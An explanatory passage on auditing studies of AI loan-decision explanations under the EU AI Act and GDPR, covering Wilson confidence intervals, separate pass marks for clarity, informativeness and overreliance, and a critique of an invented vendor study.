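| NIST's "meaningful" principle | Intended readers | Voluntary |
| Fraunhofer catalogue | Users and people affected | Voluntary |
| AI Act, Article 86 | People affected by a decision | Applies since 2 August 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Organisations using the system | Applies from 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (AI in regulated products) |

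The start date for Article 86 comes from artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. The dates for Article 13 come from a July 2026 amending regulation, available on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database. The amendment also postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Because Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, it is unclear whether Cora can already rely on it.

She may not need to. BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper by a European consumer organisation, describes a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. Article 86 does not apply to decisions covered by that right.

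Technical standards could still provide a numerical threshold, since under the AI Act, systems that follow the EU's harmonised standards are presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. But by October 2026 only one such standard, on quality management, had appeared, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

BEUC argues that an explanation should let people recognise when their rights have been violated and decide whether to complain. The bank could test this by showing participants a mix of correct refusals and refusals whose letters reveal a mistake, such as the wrong income, and asking which ones they would contest.

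### How little a small test proves

Suppose 20 people read the letter and 18 of them answer a comprehension question correctly. That is 90%, but another 20 people might have done worse. The Wilson method gives a 95% interval for the share of all such readers who would answer correctly:

(*p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p̂* is the observed share, 0.9, *n* is the number of people, 20, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. This gives

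(0.9 + 0.096 ± 0.163) / 1.192,

or about 70% to 97%. The result is therefore compatible with a letter that three readers in ten misunderstand. A simpler formula, *p̂* ± 1.96√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*), would give 77% to 103%, which is impossible. The Wilson method avoids this problem, which is common in small groups when nearly everyone gives the same answer.

| People | Interval if 90% answer correctly | Correct answers needed for an interval entirely above 80% |
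|---|---|---|
| 20 | 70–97% | 20 |
| 50 | 79–96% | 46 |
| 100 | 83–94% | 88 |
| 200 | 85–93% | 172 |

Small tests can also fail good letters. If the whole interval has to be above 80%, a letter tested on 20 people passes only if all 20 understand it. A letter that 95% of readers understand would pass this test only 36% of the time, but it would almost always pass a test with 100 people.

The developer could instead apply the 80% mark to the observed share, but then a letter that exactly 80% of readers understand would pass about half the time. Applying the mark to the lower end of the interval is better when the developer has to show that a letter is clear. If the interval includes the mark, the result is inconclusive, and an auditor shouldn't count it as a pass.

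The interval accounts only for random variation in who is sampled. If all 20 participants work for the developer, it doesn't show how well the bank's customers would do.

### A separate mark for each property

To judge whether an explanation is clear, the developer should list the points every reader needs to understand. In Cora's letter, these are that the bank refused her application, that it gave her age as the reason, and that asking for less would not have helped. Each point needs to pass separately, because someone who misses only the third would score 67% but might waste time applying for $1,400.

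The pass mark should depend on how much harm a misunderstanding could do. If 10,000 people a year receive the letter and 80% understand a point, 2,000 do not. The bank might accept this if a phone call can clear up the confusion, but not if the confusion could make people miss the deadline for an appeal.

A test in which every point has to pass needs more people. Suppose 90% of readers understand each of the three points, and the whole interval for each point must be above 80%. With 100 participants, each point has about an 80% chance of passing, but the chance that all three pass is only about 52% if the results for each point are independent. With 200 participants, that chance rises to about 92%.

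An average can also hide a group of readers who struggle with the letter. If 95% of native speakers understand it but only 60% of other readers do, and one reader in five is not a native speaker, the overall result is 88%. The bank should also set a pass mark for non-native speakers, and recruit enough of them to test whether the letter meets it.

For informativeness, the pass mark should be a minimum gain over the control group, because developers can raise accuracy just by choosing easy cases. The bank might require the lower end of the 95% interval for the gain to be at least five percentage points. This is stricter than requiring a significant result. A gain of eight points with an interval from four to 12 is significant but does not pass. The bank could set the minimum at the smallest gain that would justify the cost of the new letters.

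The mark for overreliance is a maximum. For example, the bank might let an explanation raise the share of wrong recommendations that loan officers accept by at most five percentage points, and require the upper end of the interval to be below that limit. For applicants, the bank can use the test in which they choose which refusals to contest. If a letter shows the data behind the decision, people should accept fewer wrong refusals than they would with a plain letter. The bank also needs to limit how many correct refusals they contest, or a letter that makes people suspicious of every refusal could pass.

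Combining the three measures into one score would hide failures. In this invented example, the two letters have the same average:

| | Letter A | Letter B | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key points understood | 95% | 82% | 80% |
| Bank's decisions predicted correctly (control group: 60%) | 80% | 68% | 65% |
| Wrong refusals contested | 35% | 60% | 55% |
| Average | 70% | 70% | – |

Even ignoring sampling error, only letter B passes. Readers of letter A would let 65% of the wrong refusals stand, but its other results are good enough to offset this in the average. Including a satisfaction rating would hide such a failure even more easily. A bank that has to choose one letter may still want to rank them by a single score, but it should rank only those that pass all three tests.

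The developer should record the marks in the dated plan before collecting any answers. Even then, a developer who knows the questions can write a letter that answers them and little else. The auditor can guard against this by adding questions the developer hasn't seen.

### Questions to ask about a finished study

1. Do the participants resemble the people who will read the explanation?
2. Who chose the cases, and by what rule?
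3. Did the cases include some that the system got wrong?
4. What did the control group see, and did the researchers assign people to groups at random?
5. Could participants read the system's answer in the explanation?
6. Did participants have to use what they had learned, or only say what they thought of the explanation?
7. How many people and cases were there, and how wide are the intervals?
8. Did the researchers choose the main measure and the pass mark before they saw the results?
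9. How many people did they exclude from each group, and why?
10. Did anyone check that the explanations match what the system does?
11. Did the study test everything that its conclusion claims?

If a report doesn't answer one of these questions, the auditor should ask the researchers before assuming the study is flawed. They may, for example, have assigned people at random and forgotten to mention it.

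### An invented report

> We asked 24 colleagues to try LoanClear, our tool for explaining a bank's loan decisions. They first predicted the model's decisions on ten applications without explanations and got 61% right. They then saw the same applications with explanations and got 93% right. Our product team had picked applications with typical explanations, and the model had decided all ten correctly. We removed four people who answered too quickly. Of the other 20, 18 agreed that the explanations were clear, well above our target of 80%. LoanClear is clear and informative, and helps customers spot errors.

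Roughly in the order of the questions above, its faults are:

| Fault | What it could have produced |
|---|---|
| The participants work for the company | Higher scores and kinder ratings than customers would give |
| The product team picked the applications | Explanations that are better than usual |
| The model was right every time | Correct predictions by people who simply judged the applicants well |
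| Everyone saw the same applications twice, and there was no control group | A gain from practice or extra time |
| The explanations were visible during the second round | Correct answers copied from the explanations |
| The measure of clearness was whether people agreed that the explanations were clear | A high score from people who had misunderstood them |
| Only 20 people remained | A pass by luck, since the interval runs from 70% to 97% |
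| The report gives no date for the 80% target | A target chosen to fit the result |
| The company removed four people | A pass that depends on who was left out |
| Nobody compared the explanations with the model | Convincing reasons that had nothing to do with the decisions |
| The company claims that LoanClear helps customers spot errors | A claim with no evidence, since there were no errors to spot |

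The visible explanations alone could account for the whole rise from 61% to 93%. The exclusions could account for why the study passed on clearness. If the four excluded people had been counted and none had agreed that the explanations were clear, the result would have been 18 out of 24, or 75%, with an interval from 55% to 88%.

Yet the study nearly meets the criterion for clarity that Poretschkin and colleagues suggest, because 90% of the remaining testers confirmed that the explanations were clear. Its obvious failure is that the testers were company staff, who do not match the intended readers. An auditor who relied on that criterion alone might only ask the company to repeat the survey with customers.

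LoanClear's explanations may still be good. The auditor could start by asking for the four missing people's answers and any document showing when the company set its target, since neither requires a new test. To support its claim that the explanations are informative, the company would need a new forward simulation test with loan applicants and a control group.
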